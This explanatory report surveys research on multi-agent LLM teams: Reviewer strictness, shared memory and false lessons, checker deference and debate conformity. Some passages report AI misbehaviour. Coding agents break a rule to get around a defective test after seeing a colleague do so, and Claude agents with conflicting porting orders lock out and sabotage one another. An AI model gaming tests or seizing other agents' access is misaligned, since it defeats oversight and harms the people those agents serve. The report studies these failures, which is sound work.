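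This is the best evidence that the Reviewer's refusals, rather than the division of labour itself, were holding the team back. A second analysis gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers cut short the runs without roles so that both teams had received the same number of verdicts on each problem. The difference in recovery almost disappeared: the team with roles was ahead by 0.9 percentage points (95 percent interval from −1.4 to +3.3). But in about half the pairs, the team with roles had received only one verdict, a fail, so cutting the other team's run at that point made a tie certain.

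A scoring problem adds some uncertainty, because the software graded the last answer each team submitted but recorded the last answer it held. With gemma-4 on the competition problems, the two answers differed in 17 percent of the role team's runs that began with a wrong answer. Correcting for this moves the matched comparison to 2.9 points in favour of roles. Role prompts may therefore help a team use each verdict slightly better, while causing it to receive fewer of them.

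These tests favoured frequent submission because the evaluator had the correct answer. It compared every submission with that answer, and a pass ended the run, so a team could never submit a correct answer and then change it to a wrong one. The evaluator also had the answer when it wrote its hints, although at most 2.3 percent of failing verdicts contained the exact answer. The researchers treat the results for the forced submissions and for the team without roles that received feedback as exploratory, because they added both after settling their original plan.

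Both Argonne experiments used open-weight models on text problems with definite answers. A stronger model might need fewer verdicts, or its Reviewer might judge better when to submit. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that outside feedback helped a large model less than a small one. In tests with deliberately damaged responses, feedback raised the large model's success from 86 to 96 percent and the small one's from 43 to 78 percent.

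### When a strict Reviewer is worth having

A strict Reviewer reduces the number of evaluations, so its value depends on how much each one costs. In the second Argonne experiment, teams that had failed once and received a second verdict passed about a quarter of the time. The pass rate for third and fourth verdicts was about a tenth. If tokens cost nothing, a second evaluation on such problems is worth running when it costs less than about a quarter of the value of a solved problem, and a third or fourth when it costs less than about a tenth of that value.

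Running a test suite or a proof checker usually costs far less than that, so a Reviewer that blocks access to one loses cheap, reliable information. A laboratory experiment may cost far more, in which case a Reviewer that stops most bad attempts can save more than it costs, even if it sometimes delays a good one.

The evaluator also has to be reliable. Suppose it approves 20 percent of wrong answers, and its mistakes are independent. A team that submits four different wrong answers has a 59 percent chance of getting at least one approved (1 − 0.8⁴).

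The July paper includes a simple way to compare whole arrangements by cost. If an arrangement uses T tokens and V evaluations per problem, solves a share A of the problems, and each evaluation costs as much as λ tokens, then the cost per solved problem is:

(T + λV) / A

With the July figures, the single agent with retries is cheapest when one evaluation costs less than about a million tokens. Above that, open discussion is cheapest because its first submissions are right more often and it needs fewer evaluations. The pipeline is never the cheapest. It called the evaluator more often than the discussion did, so a Reviewer does not always reduce the number of evaluations. This formula counts no cost for an unsolved problem beyond the wasted attempt, which makes the single agent look better than it would where failures are expensive.

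### Enforcing roles through message formats

If agents drift from roles set only by written instructions, a developer can build the roles into the software. Yang and colleagues did this by requiring each agent to fill in a fixed form. The Planner's form had no place for a final answer. The Executor received the completed plan and the problem, but not the rest of the conversation. The Reviewer could accept the Executor's answer or criticise a particular part of it, but could not write its own answer.

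The forms stopped the Planner from giving final answers, but not from working out the problem. Even with the forms, a model acting as judge found no real division of labour in 7 to 19 percent of the first cycles it examined.

Enforcement also made the Reviewer less strict, though the researchers did not establish why. With Llama-3.3, the Reviewer approved 1.84 answers per failed run, up from 0.32. Recovery rose with all three models, but the increase was statistically clear only for Llama-3.3. However, when an agent filled in its form incorrectly, the software asked it to try again, and the run ended without a result if the agent ran out of retries.

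| Model | Recovery, role prompts | Recovery, enforced formats | Unfinished runs, enforced formats | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4 | 22.2% | 31.4% | 8.0% | −2.25 points |
| gpt-oss | 32.4% | 39.5% | 9.9% | −0.50 points |
| Llama-3.3 | 1.4% | 13.9% | 17.0% | +1.75 points |

At most 2.5 percent of runs went unfinished in the versions with ordinary prompts. The last column counts unfinished runs as wrong, as the researchers decided before collecting data. Only the loss for gemma-4 is statistically clear. Excluding unfinished runs would have made enforcement appear to help all three models, by 1.9, 3.6 and 4.5 points. A developer who measures accuracy only on completed runs could easily make this mistake.

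Some of the damage may come from hiding the conversation from the Executor. Restoring it raised gemma-4's accuracy by 4.5 points over the enforced version, mostly because fewer runs ended prematurely, but did not improve gpt-oss's accuracy. Technical limits can also look like a failure to follow instructions. The researchers stopped an early trial after finding that 74 percent of the rejected messages had hit the token limit partway through a form, and they doubled the limit for the main experiment.

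A comparison with single agents gives another reason not to assume that a team needs stricter roles. Under the same cap on model calls, the gemma-4 team with ordinary role prompts solved 84.6 percent of the problems, while one gemma-4 agent had solved 86.9 percent in an earlier set of runs. For gpt-oss, the team beat the single agent by 1.3 points, which could be chance.

### Designing a team that uses its criticism

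These results suggest that a developer should decide separately who may submit an answer and who reviews it. If the booking system checks timetables for free, the software can submit every new timetable and still have the checker criticise each one. If each request takes an hour of the venue manager's time, it makes sense to wait for the checker's approval. The Argonne experiments did not test intermediate rules, such as submitting after two refusals in a row.

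The evaluator's response should go to every agent that can act on it. If the booking system reports that room B is closed and only the lead agent receives this message, the actor may keep using the room. Yang and colleagues also recommend listing the information in each prompt before changing it, because rewriting an agent's role can accidentally remove the feedback from its prompt.

Where the criticism appears also seems to matter, as the small gain from placing it beside the answer suggests, and so may the label on the earlier answer. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) showed models the same wrong claim, changing only whether it appeared as the model's own thought or as text from elsewhere. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from outside, and the difference was statistically significant in 10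 of 12 settings. This suggests giving the actor its failed timetable as a document to revise instead of as its own previous message. However, the best label varied with the task, and an actor that points out an error must still fix it.

Starting a clean conversation can stop a model from repeating its answers, but the new answers often still fail. In Jiang and colleagues' writing tasks, two models that had begun repeating themselves received the same draft and list of broken rules, with or without the earlier conversation. Removing the conversation made them 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to produce something new on the next attempt. Their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22 and 8 percent.

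For each correct objection, a developer should therefore log both whether the next answer changed and whether it was right. If the answer rarely changes, the developer can move the criticism or let the checker propose a replacement. If it changes but stays wrong, the actor probably needs better information, such as an evaluator's hint or a failure analyst's explanation of the cause. The developer should also log how often criticism makes a correct answer wrong, since a team that accepts every objection will have high uptake but may still do worse than one agent working alone.

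## How can agents share lessons without spreading mistakes?

If one agent explains why the venue's booking system rejected a timetable, the other agents on the team can use that explanation, but they may all act on it even if it is wrong.

### What agents share, and how

Agents share four main kinds of material:

| Material | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectories | The full record of a failed attempt at the timetable | Too long to reread before every decision |
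| Written lessons | "Place talks 2, 5, 9 and 11 first" | May be wrong, and usually leave out the evidence |
| Finished results | A timetable that passed the checker | Only as reliable as the check |
| Task status | "Agent 3 is working on the afternoon talks" | Goes out of date |

Agents can pass on lessons in messages, but a message reaches only its recipients, who lose it once it drops out of their context windows. A shared file, such as ACE's playbook, is open to every agent, including those that start later, but two agents that edit it at the same time can overwrite each other's work. A database can prevent this by applying conflicting changes one at a time, so if two agents try to claim the same task, only one succeeds. A dependency graph also records which tasks depend on others, for instance that nobody can print the conference programme until the timetable is final.

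### How a false lesson survives

Suppose the booking system has a brief fault just as the actor requests room C. The failure analyst blames the room and writes "Room C cannot be booked". Every actor that reads this lesson avoids room C, so the team never finds out that the room is available. If the lesson were instead "Room C is always free", actors would keep requesting the room and would discover the mistake the first time the system refused.

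Sharing can make the problem worse. Suppose one way of booking rooms works 90 percent of the time and another works 60 percent of the time. Ten agents each use the better method once, and any agent that learns of a failure switches to the other method for good. If each agent has its own memory, one of the ten switches on average. If they share their lessons, a single failure is enough to make all ten switch, and the chance of at least one failure is:

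1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The agents would do much better if they shared their results and compared success rates. The better method would then look no better than the other only if it failed at least four times in ten, which has about a 1 percent chance. Pooling results does not remove the risk entirely, though. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who shared everything sometimes still gave up on the better method after an unlucky start.

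Memory also makes a mistake last longer. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) points out that a misleading pattern in ordinary reasoning disappears when the response ends, but one in an agent's memory remains available at every later step. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives an example from a tower-building game. One agent wrote in its notes that the "Place" action could not stack blocks reliably and recommended throwing them instead. This was false, and the agent was among the weakest builders in its group. The researchers suspect that such beliefs explain why some agents played worse after 30 hours than at the start. Different agents had recorded different false beliefs, so the researchers suggest that sharing notes might help agents correct one another.

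A false lesson can survive even when the prompt contradicts it. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of Reflexion running on GPT-3.5 in ALFWorld. The agent failed at least once, and so wrote at least one reflection, in 50 of the 134 household tasks. In 16 of these 50, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the object the agent had to handle. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, although the software showed it the correct task before every attempt.

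Repeated reflections might only mean that a task is hard. To test this, the researchers reran the 16 tasks and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. On its first attempt, the agent solved two tasks that had taken it seven and eight attempts with memory. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts, so the researchers concluded that these were too hard for the model with or without memory.

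That conclusion is doubtful. Dixit and colleagues write that the agent with memory solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but their results table shows it solving ten of the 14 supposedly impossible ones in two to nine attempts. If the table is right, memory may have helped on more tasks than it harmed. The experiment is good evidence that false reflections can hold an agent back on particular tasks, but not that the agent would do better without memory.

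A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on the same 16 tasks, but it solved only two of them. Forgetting the task may therefore be mainly a weakness of older models.

### When bad luck becomes a lesson

Current models can still draw a false lesson from a real failure. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether one unlucky outcome can turn a model against a good decision.

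The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. A log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs showed that one succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent. In the main condition, an agent had just chosen the better tool, which failed because of a passing error. The rest of the test had two steps:

1. A model read the record of the failed run and wrote a lesson, following instructions from an existing memory system called ReasoningBank.
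2. A fresh session of the same model saw the complete log, the result of the last run and one memory item. It then chose a tool for the next run.

The gap between the tools was large enough that one more failure could not change which had the better record. The lesson also contained no information about the tools that was missing from the log and the last result. Even so, it changed some of the choices. The table gives averages over 11 models:

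| Memory item shown after the failure | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson from a successful run with the better tool | 0.4% |
| A lesson from the failed run | 11.6% |

Neither the failure nor the lesson alone made the models choose the worse tool. After a failure, they almost always chose correctly if the memory item was irrelevant. When the prompt reported that the last run had succeeded, the lesson led them to the worse tool only 0.2 percent of the time.

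Nakayashiki quotes three lessons that changed a model's choice. Each recommended switching tools after a mid-run error, and the model that read it applied this advice to its first choice in the next run. ReasoningBank's instructions may encourage such lessons because they call for recovery procedures after every failure, even one that warrants no change. The experiment did not measure how common such lessons were.

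Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading the lesson from the failed run, but Qwen 3.8 Max chose it 39 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28 percent. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 described the failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

The lesson's effect was only about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. It was about 18 points in the other half, but there a model could reasonably have suspected that the better tool was still broken, so choosing the worse one was not clearly a mistake.

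Lessons from lucky successes did little harm. After the worse tool had happened to succeed, models given a lesson from that run chose that tool again 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for models given an irrelevant fact. The harmful lessons therefore came from failures. These are also the hardest to correct, because they steer agents away from the tool they would have to use to discover that the lesson is wrong.

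Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Adding three sentences that asked the model to judge whether the decision had been sound at the time reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. Using the same instructions after successes and failures, and letting the model say that nothing needed to change, reduced them to 3.1 percent. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The tests never included a tool that had really broken down, so they can't show whether these instructions would make agents too slow to react to one.

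Management researchers call a similar problem in human organisations "superstitious learning", in which people learn a false connection between an action and an outcome. Lattimer and colleagues report that it affects AI agents too.

### Letting agents check the evidence

Unlike the models in Nakayashiki's experiment, which had the log, an agent that reads a lesson from a shared memory often has no record to check it against. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with WikiTrace, a system that links every lesson to its source.

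Each lesson in WikiTrace states a piece of advice, the situations it is meant for, and whether its source run succeeded or failed. It links to a short explanation of that outcome and to the complete trajectory. An agent starts a task with all the lessons in its prompt. Its instructions are to open the source if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, or if an action fails.

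The researchers tested the system on eight sets of tasks and compared it with an agent that had the same lessons without the links:

| Version | Average score | Failures on tasks the agent usually solves without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their sources | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The last column for the agent without memory comes from a second run, and shows how often it fails such tasks through ordinary variation. The lessons produced most of the improvement in the average score, and the links added 3.2 points. The links added 1.8 points with another model on three of the eight sets. The linked version cost 1.17 times as much per task as the version without links.

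Access to the sources may not explain all the difference. On the text-based tasks, the linked version outscored the unlinked one even in runs where the agent never opened a source. In those runs, the agent reported using 19 to 28 percent fewer lessons. The instructions about when to check may have made the agent more cautious in general.

Links to records of past runs can break the cycle that keeps a false lesson in use, as happened in one Minecraft crafting task. A lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the record of a successful run, saw that the procedure had worked and used it. It did not have to risk testing the procedure itself, but only because an earlier run had already tried it.

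To find out why memory causes failures, Lee and colleagues also collected 355 failures across five memory systems, all on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared the failed and successful runs, and traced 52 percent of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed. In 20 percent of all the failures, the lesson was wrong. In another 24 percent, the agent had applied a valid lesson to the wrong situation or used it incorrectly. These figures depend on the language model's classification of the runs, but they suggest that a memory containing only true lessons would still cause some failures.

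Evidence can also help an agent write the lesson. Dixit and colleagues had a program search each trajectory for repeated actions and actions that had no effect, then add them to the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the correct object rose from 0 to 86 percent. However, the new prompt also repeated the task and told the model to name exact objects, so the added evidence may not account for all of the rise. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, compared with two when it had no memory.

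### Deciding which lessons to store

A team can also check material before storing it. *DeepEdu-F* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes REPAIR, an extension of ACE for a Vietnamese tutoring system. REPAIR keeps a separate memory of past failures and adds a failure only if a program confirms that the answer was wrong. The language model that diagnosed the failure plays no part in this decision. The rules also exclude technical faults and ambiguous questions. When the Reflector analyses a new attempt, it can draw on up to five related failures from this memory.

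The researchers tested REPAIR with a small model, Qwen3 4B. Their baseline was a version of ACE that could add entries to its playbook but never change or remove them. With the memory of confirmed failures, accuracy rose from 53.6 to 57.9 percent on FiNER and from 70.0 to 78.0 percent on Formula. The researchers did not repeat the runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. They also did not test a memory of unconfirmed failures, so the gains may come from remembering past failures, whether or not those failures were confirmed.

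An agent can confirm that a failure happened and still explain it wrongly. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the better tool did fail, yet the lesson was misleading. REPAIR's rule against storing technical faults could help in such cases, but only if the system can recognise those faults.

Agents also need a way to revise or remove stored lessons. When Nguyen and colleagues let the add-only playbook grow through 1,000 training steps, it reached 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Accuracy on FiNER peaked at 57 percent after 150 steps and ended at 7 percent. By then, at least 90 percent of the model's responses had no readable answer or the wrong number of labels, so the main problem may have been the playbook's length rather than false lessons. Letting the Curator merge similar entries raised final accuracy to 60.0 percent on FiNER and 78.0 percent on Formula, about as much as adding the failure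 memory did.

REPAIR can also delete an entry once it has at least four more "harmful" marks than "helpful" ones. This works for advice that leads to visible errors. It may miss a false lesson such as "Room C cannot be booked", because an actor that follows it books another room and sees no error.

A more general safeguard is to have one agent write a lesson and another agent or program decide whether to accept it. A second copy of the same model may find the same false explanation convincing, so testing the lesson is likely to be a stronger check than asking for a second opinion. Lee and colleagues mention two such systems. SkillOpt accepts a change to an agent's skills only after testing it on separate tasks, and ReMe updates or removes memories according to how useful they later turn out to be. REPAIR's results do not show how much the separation itself helps, because no version of REPAIR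 let the language model confirm its own failures.

The test must also be sound. *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School in which coding agents worked with a defective automated test and were told not to get around it. In one team experiment, 94 percent of the agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rule themselves, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only legitimate work. A memory that admitted every solution passing the test would have stored the shortcut as a success. Models again differed: Claude Opus 5.5 saw a colleague's accepted shortcut in 84 trials and recognised every time that the test was faulty. In networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11 to 30 percent over successive rounds, but warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread.

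### Knowledge that never gets shared

A team can also fail when its agents don't share useful facts. Suppose four agents are choosing between two venues. They all know the same three advantages of venue A, and each knows a different advantage of venue B. If every advantage counts equally, each agent starts out preferring A, three to one. But together they know four advantages of B, which makes B the better choice.

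Researchers call this a hidden profile. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on similar choices about hiring, investment and property, with 400 trials per model. The agents discussed each choice and then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85 percent of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time. Those other groups did worse than chance because the facts that all the agents knew pointed to the wrong option.

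A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the difficulty was in bringing the evidence together rather than weighing it. An agent might never have mentioned its private fact, or might have mentioned it and then given in to the majority. The scores don't show which happened. Either way, the single agent's success suggests that when the facts fit in one context window, a simple remedy is to collect everything each agent knows before anyone votes and let one agent decide.

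Agents can also err by believing every report. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. It relied on four scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, so it could find out only by noticing that this scout's reports contradicted the others. When the scout lied more often, the accuracy of route choices fell to about 62 percent for the Claude Sonnet models but stayed near 85 percent for Mythos 5.

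In the hidden-profile test, an agent has to take one dissenting colleague seriously, while in the scout test it has to stop believing one. Anthropic notes that making agents more trusting or more sceptical in general would improve one result and worsen the other. Agents need reasons to trust a particular report, and a shared memory could supply some by recording who made each report and whether that agent's earlier reports proved correct.

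### Keeping track of a large project

When the parts of a job depend on one another, agents need to know what the others have finished and are working on, as well as the lessons they have learned.

Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game in a shared code repository. With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes respectively, but added few of them to the main version of the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by each staying in their own files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 had agents that did a good deal of work on shared files and also had a high rate of accepted changes. The games were poor with every model, including those whose agents coordinated better.

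Claude agents had more success proving Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Anthropic, the agents made some progress in their first attempts, but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. After the researchers moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform for writing computer-checkable mathematics, dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days, using about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

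Prove2Me organises the work as a dependency graph. Each statement links to the smaller statements its proof relies on, and the links never form a loop, so no statement can be part of its own proof. Any agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones. An agent looking for work can use the graph to find unproved statements that are ready, without having to remember the whole project. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results. The graph may not fully explain the platform's results, because the platform made other improvements too, such as keeping statements and proofs in separate files so that Lean could process them faster.

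Lean accepts only valid proofs, which protected the team from false results. But it did not show when an unproved statement was false, and agents might have wasted a lot of time trying to prove one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that other agents usually checked each new statement before anyone started work on it, and they caught several false ones early. This is an example of having one agent write something and another decide whether to accept it.

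Estimates of the remaining work were harder to check. One agent had labelled a statement as a few days' work, but another looked at the proposed proof and found that it relied on a theorem expected to take months.

The later team of 1,000 agents coordinated through its shared database instead of Prove2Me. According to Martin, the researchers chose an SQL database, which stores data in tables, partly because it could handle changes from all the agents at once. One lead agent divided the work among the other 999, which submitted their proofs to a shared repository where a program checked them. The team used a third as many output tokens as the earlier team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

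The run shows that a strong model can coordinate a very large team with general-purpose tools, at least when the agents start with a good outline and a program checks every finished piece. These figures don't show that a database is better than a dependency graph, because the later team had a newer model and started with some of the earlier project's proofs and a list of statements that divided the theorem into milestones.

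## What happens when the agents' goals conflict?

Better records help agents that want the same outcome, but agents that want different outcomes can know exactly what the others are doing and still work against them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) uses "miscoordination" for cases where agents share an objective but fail to act together, and "conflict" for cases where their objectives differ and they reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other.

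Agents are a team with a shared objective when they succeed or fail together. Two agents that both want the only free hour in the main hall are rivals, even though they want the same thing, because only one can have it.

Agents could disagree over booking a hall for several reasons. The searcher may have found that the projector is broken, while the actor lacks that information. The actor's instructions may reward finished timetables, while the checker's penalise mistakes. Two organisers may also have each told their own agent to book the hall at nine. Telling the actor about the projector settles the first dispute, but the organisers' agents could have all the same information about the hall and still disagree.

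### Same goal, different information

Anthropic's hidden-profile groups had this problem and often chose the worse option because each agent held a different fact. It can also arise from habits that nobody thinks to mention. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over left. Both had the goal of letting the ambulance through, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Two copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

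When agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none of them gains by lying. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less common as models improve. But they warn that conflict may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its own goals against those of others.

### When roles reward different things

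Suppose accepting a correct result is worth 1 to the team, accepting a wrong one costs 4, and rejecting any result costs 0.1 for another attempt. If a result has probability p of being correct, the team should accept it when:

p − 4(1 − p) > −0.1

This simplifies to p > 0.78, so the team should accept results that are more than 78 percent likely to be correct.

An actor rewarded for finished tasks benefits when the checker accepts everything. But if the checker loses points only for wrong acceptances, its best strategy is to accept nothing, because accepting even work that is 99 percent likely to be correct could lose it points and can't gain it any.

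Now suppose the actor produces 100 results. Sixty have a 95 percent chance of being correct, thirty have a 60 percent chance and ten have a 10 percent chance. The table shows the team's expected score if the checker estimates these chances perfectly:

| What the decision rewards | Results accepted | Team's score |
|---|---|---|
| Finished tasks | 100 | −20 |
| Avoiding wrong acceptances | 0 | −10 |
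| Correct verdicts, with both mistakes counted equally | 90 | 14 |
| The team's own gains and costs | 60 | 41 |

Rewarding the checker for accuracy leads it to accept any result that is more likely right than wrong. That includes the thirty results with a 60 percent chance of being right, which lose the team an average of one point each when accepted. Besides an instruction to be accurate, the checker needs the number of points the team loses for each kind of mistake.

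Instructions and training can push language models in these directions, even though the models don't collect points while they work. The Reviewers that withheld approval in the Argonne experiments were instructed to criticise, and a developer can train an actor to satisfy a checker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses prompts under which a critic can win together with the proposer by recognising a correct solution, but loses if it objects to a solution that the judge finds correct. This removes the incentive to reject everything, although a developer still has to decide how much each kind of mistake should count.

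A strict checker can be the right choice when wrong acceptances do a lot of harm. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 143 correct programs and 157 with bugs. It accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 26 of the correct ones. With the penalties above, it would score 98.7, about the same as a checker that accepted every correct program and eight faulty ones. If the penalty for a rejection were 1 instead of 0.1, the strict checker would score clearly lower than the other.

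The way the agent worked also suggests that its strictness did not come from weighing evidence carefully. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix. All 171 of these reviews ended in a rejection.

Another option is to accept that a checker is one-sided and interpret its verdicts accordingly. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), the verifier only looks for weaknesses in an answer. The system declines to answer if the verifier objects, and otherwise treats the answer as high-confidence. An objection then means "not safe enough to use" rather than "wrong", which suits medical questions better than tasks with a deadline, such as producing a timetable.

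### Checkers that give way

A checker with the right goal can also abandon it under pressure from a confident actor. This seems to happen mostly when the checker can't easily test the actor's claim.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models as agents that make decisions from other agents' reports. In one test, a model acting as a judge read arguments in which one side misstated a checkable fact about the case, such as a lower court's ruling. The judge also had the correct record, and only 2.9 percent of rulings repeated the misstatement as fact.

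Models found it harder to judge the quality of an argument. In another test, they decided whether a conference should accept each of 118 scientific papers. Each paper came with three vague reviews that opposed the conference's real decision and one detailed review that supported it. The models could read the whole paper, but they sided with the vague majority in 20 to 71 percent of cases.

Some of those choices may have been reasonable, since the conference could have been wrong, so the researchers also asked the models to decide from the paper alone. The vague majority raised disagreement with the conference by 17 percentage points on average. The effect was zero for Claude Opus 5 and 47 points for GLM-5.3, so a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing the model carefully.

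Models show a similar pattern with users. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer for three turns. With their reasoning modes off, eight models adopted that answer in 1.3 percent of conversations about well-established facts, but in 29.7 percent of those about logic puzzles that took many clues to check. On the hard puzzles, models adopted the wrong answer 35.5 percent of the time when they could not solve the problem themselves and 3.5 percent of the time when they could.

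The two models that the researchers retested at maximum reasoning effort stopped giving in on these puzzles altogether, down from rates of 19.2 and 12.5 percent. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than repetition. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that agents under persuasion pay more attention to conclusions and confident wording than to the explanation, but the later puzzle result suggests that a checker's ability to test the claim matters more than the actor's rhetoric. Models may still respond differently to another agent than to a user.

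Giving a checker more to read can make it less reliable. In *ReviewerToo* (2025), AI reviewers of scientific papers became less accurate after reading the authors' replies, and the researchers suspect that the reviewers deferred too much to the authors. A complaint can also lead a checker to reject good work. In a test from *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), models checked code against a list of requirements and then received a mistaken complaint with no example of a failure. They reversed 12.2 percent of their correct approvals.

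The remedy in that study was to have the checker record its verdict on each requirement before reading the complaint, then follow a rule about when to change it. Neither step worked alone, because without the record the checker had to judge the code afresh with the complaint in front of it, and without the rule it treated the complaint as an order. A checker for the conference could similarly write down each broken rule it finds before the actor defends the timetable.

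Adding a senior checker may not help. In Xie and colleagues' test, one agent recommended a decision on each paper and another made the final decision. With ordinary role prompts, the final decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases with a vague majority, though the agents may sometimes have reached the same view independently because both read the same material.

However, senior agents don't always defer. In the system behind *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, Reviewers rewrote 40.9 percent of the decisions they received from a Judge. The rate was 62.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.4 percent for Claude Opus 5. These rates don't show which changes were improvements. Frequent disagreement isn't evidence of careful checking, because *Adversarial Review* (2026) notes that a single code reviewer may raise many trivial objections and miss the real fault, or may approve everything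 without checking.

### Groups that agree too readily

Discussion among equals has the same weakness. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied debates between models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often a debate that started with at least one right answer and some disagreement failed to end with the right answer. They call this disagreement collapse. The table shows results for copies of Qwen3-32B on questions about common sense:

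| Arrangement | Accuracy | Disagreement collapse |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.5% | – |
| Two debaters | 83.6% | 82% |
| Two debaters and a judge | 86.7% | 41% |
| Three debaters | 85.6% | 43% |
| Three debaters and a judge | 86.1% | 50% |

The judge seems to halve the collapse rate for two debaters, but part of that drop comes from how collapse is defined. Without a judge, a debate counted as a collapse if the agents still disagreed at the end, even if one of them had kept the right answer. A debate with a judge can't collapse in this way, because the judge always picks an answer. The accuracy figures are a fairer guide, and they differ only slightly from those for one agent working alone.

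Yao and colleagues found that the agents that most often abandoned right answers also tended to echo the other agents most, with a correlation of 0.90. However, a language model scored the echoing from the conversation, and it may have counted the change of answer itself as echoing.

They also used prompts to make each debater more agreeable or more stubborn. Pairs of highly agreeable agents generally did worst. The researchers recommend mixing agreeable and stubborn agents, but two stubborn agents did best when Qwen debated Llama on the common-sense questions. Accuracy in that test ranged only from 79 to 82 percent, so personality prompts are a fairly weak tool.

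Larger groups can fail to choose a right answer that one of their agents already has. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, put ten copies of a small model through three rounds of discussion followed by a vote. Agents adopted the group's most common answer up to 85.5 percent of the time. In the worst case, at least one agent had the right answer 32.3 percentage points more often than the group chose it. Agents conformed strongly even when they heard from only two others.

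The discussions were no more accurate than having each agent revise its own answer, and they used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and none had a role, so stronger models with separate duties might do better. Still, the results show why opposing goals aren't enough to create useful disagreement, since an agent that agrees too easily will soon stop acting on the goal it was given.

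### Three agents, three programming languages

Agents that work for different people can receive conflicting instructions that they cannot reconcile by discussing the facts. Anthropic tested this in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model had instructions to port the same Python program, each to a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They worked for up to four hours from separate virtual machines, with the program on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

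Every model soon treated the others' obstruction as deliberate. The agents shut down one another's work, locked one another out and disguised their own programs to protect them. Telling the agents about one another from the start might have prevented the suspicion, but their instructions would still have conflicted.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group was the runs that never settled.

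| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or without a settlement |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 98 percent in a truce |

Anthropic thinks the 4.6 models kept escalating because they did not consider what the others were trying to do. In successful truces, agents recognised that their colleagues were following different orders. They often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

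The 98 percent figure describes only how the runs ended, and some runs included hostile actions before that. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by locking out the others, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can take forceful action faster and is not reliably more cooperative. This supports Hammond and colleagues' warning that better models won't necessarily have fewer conflicts.

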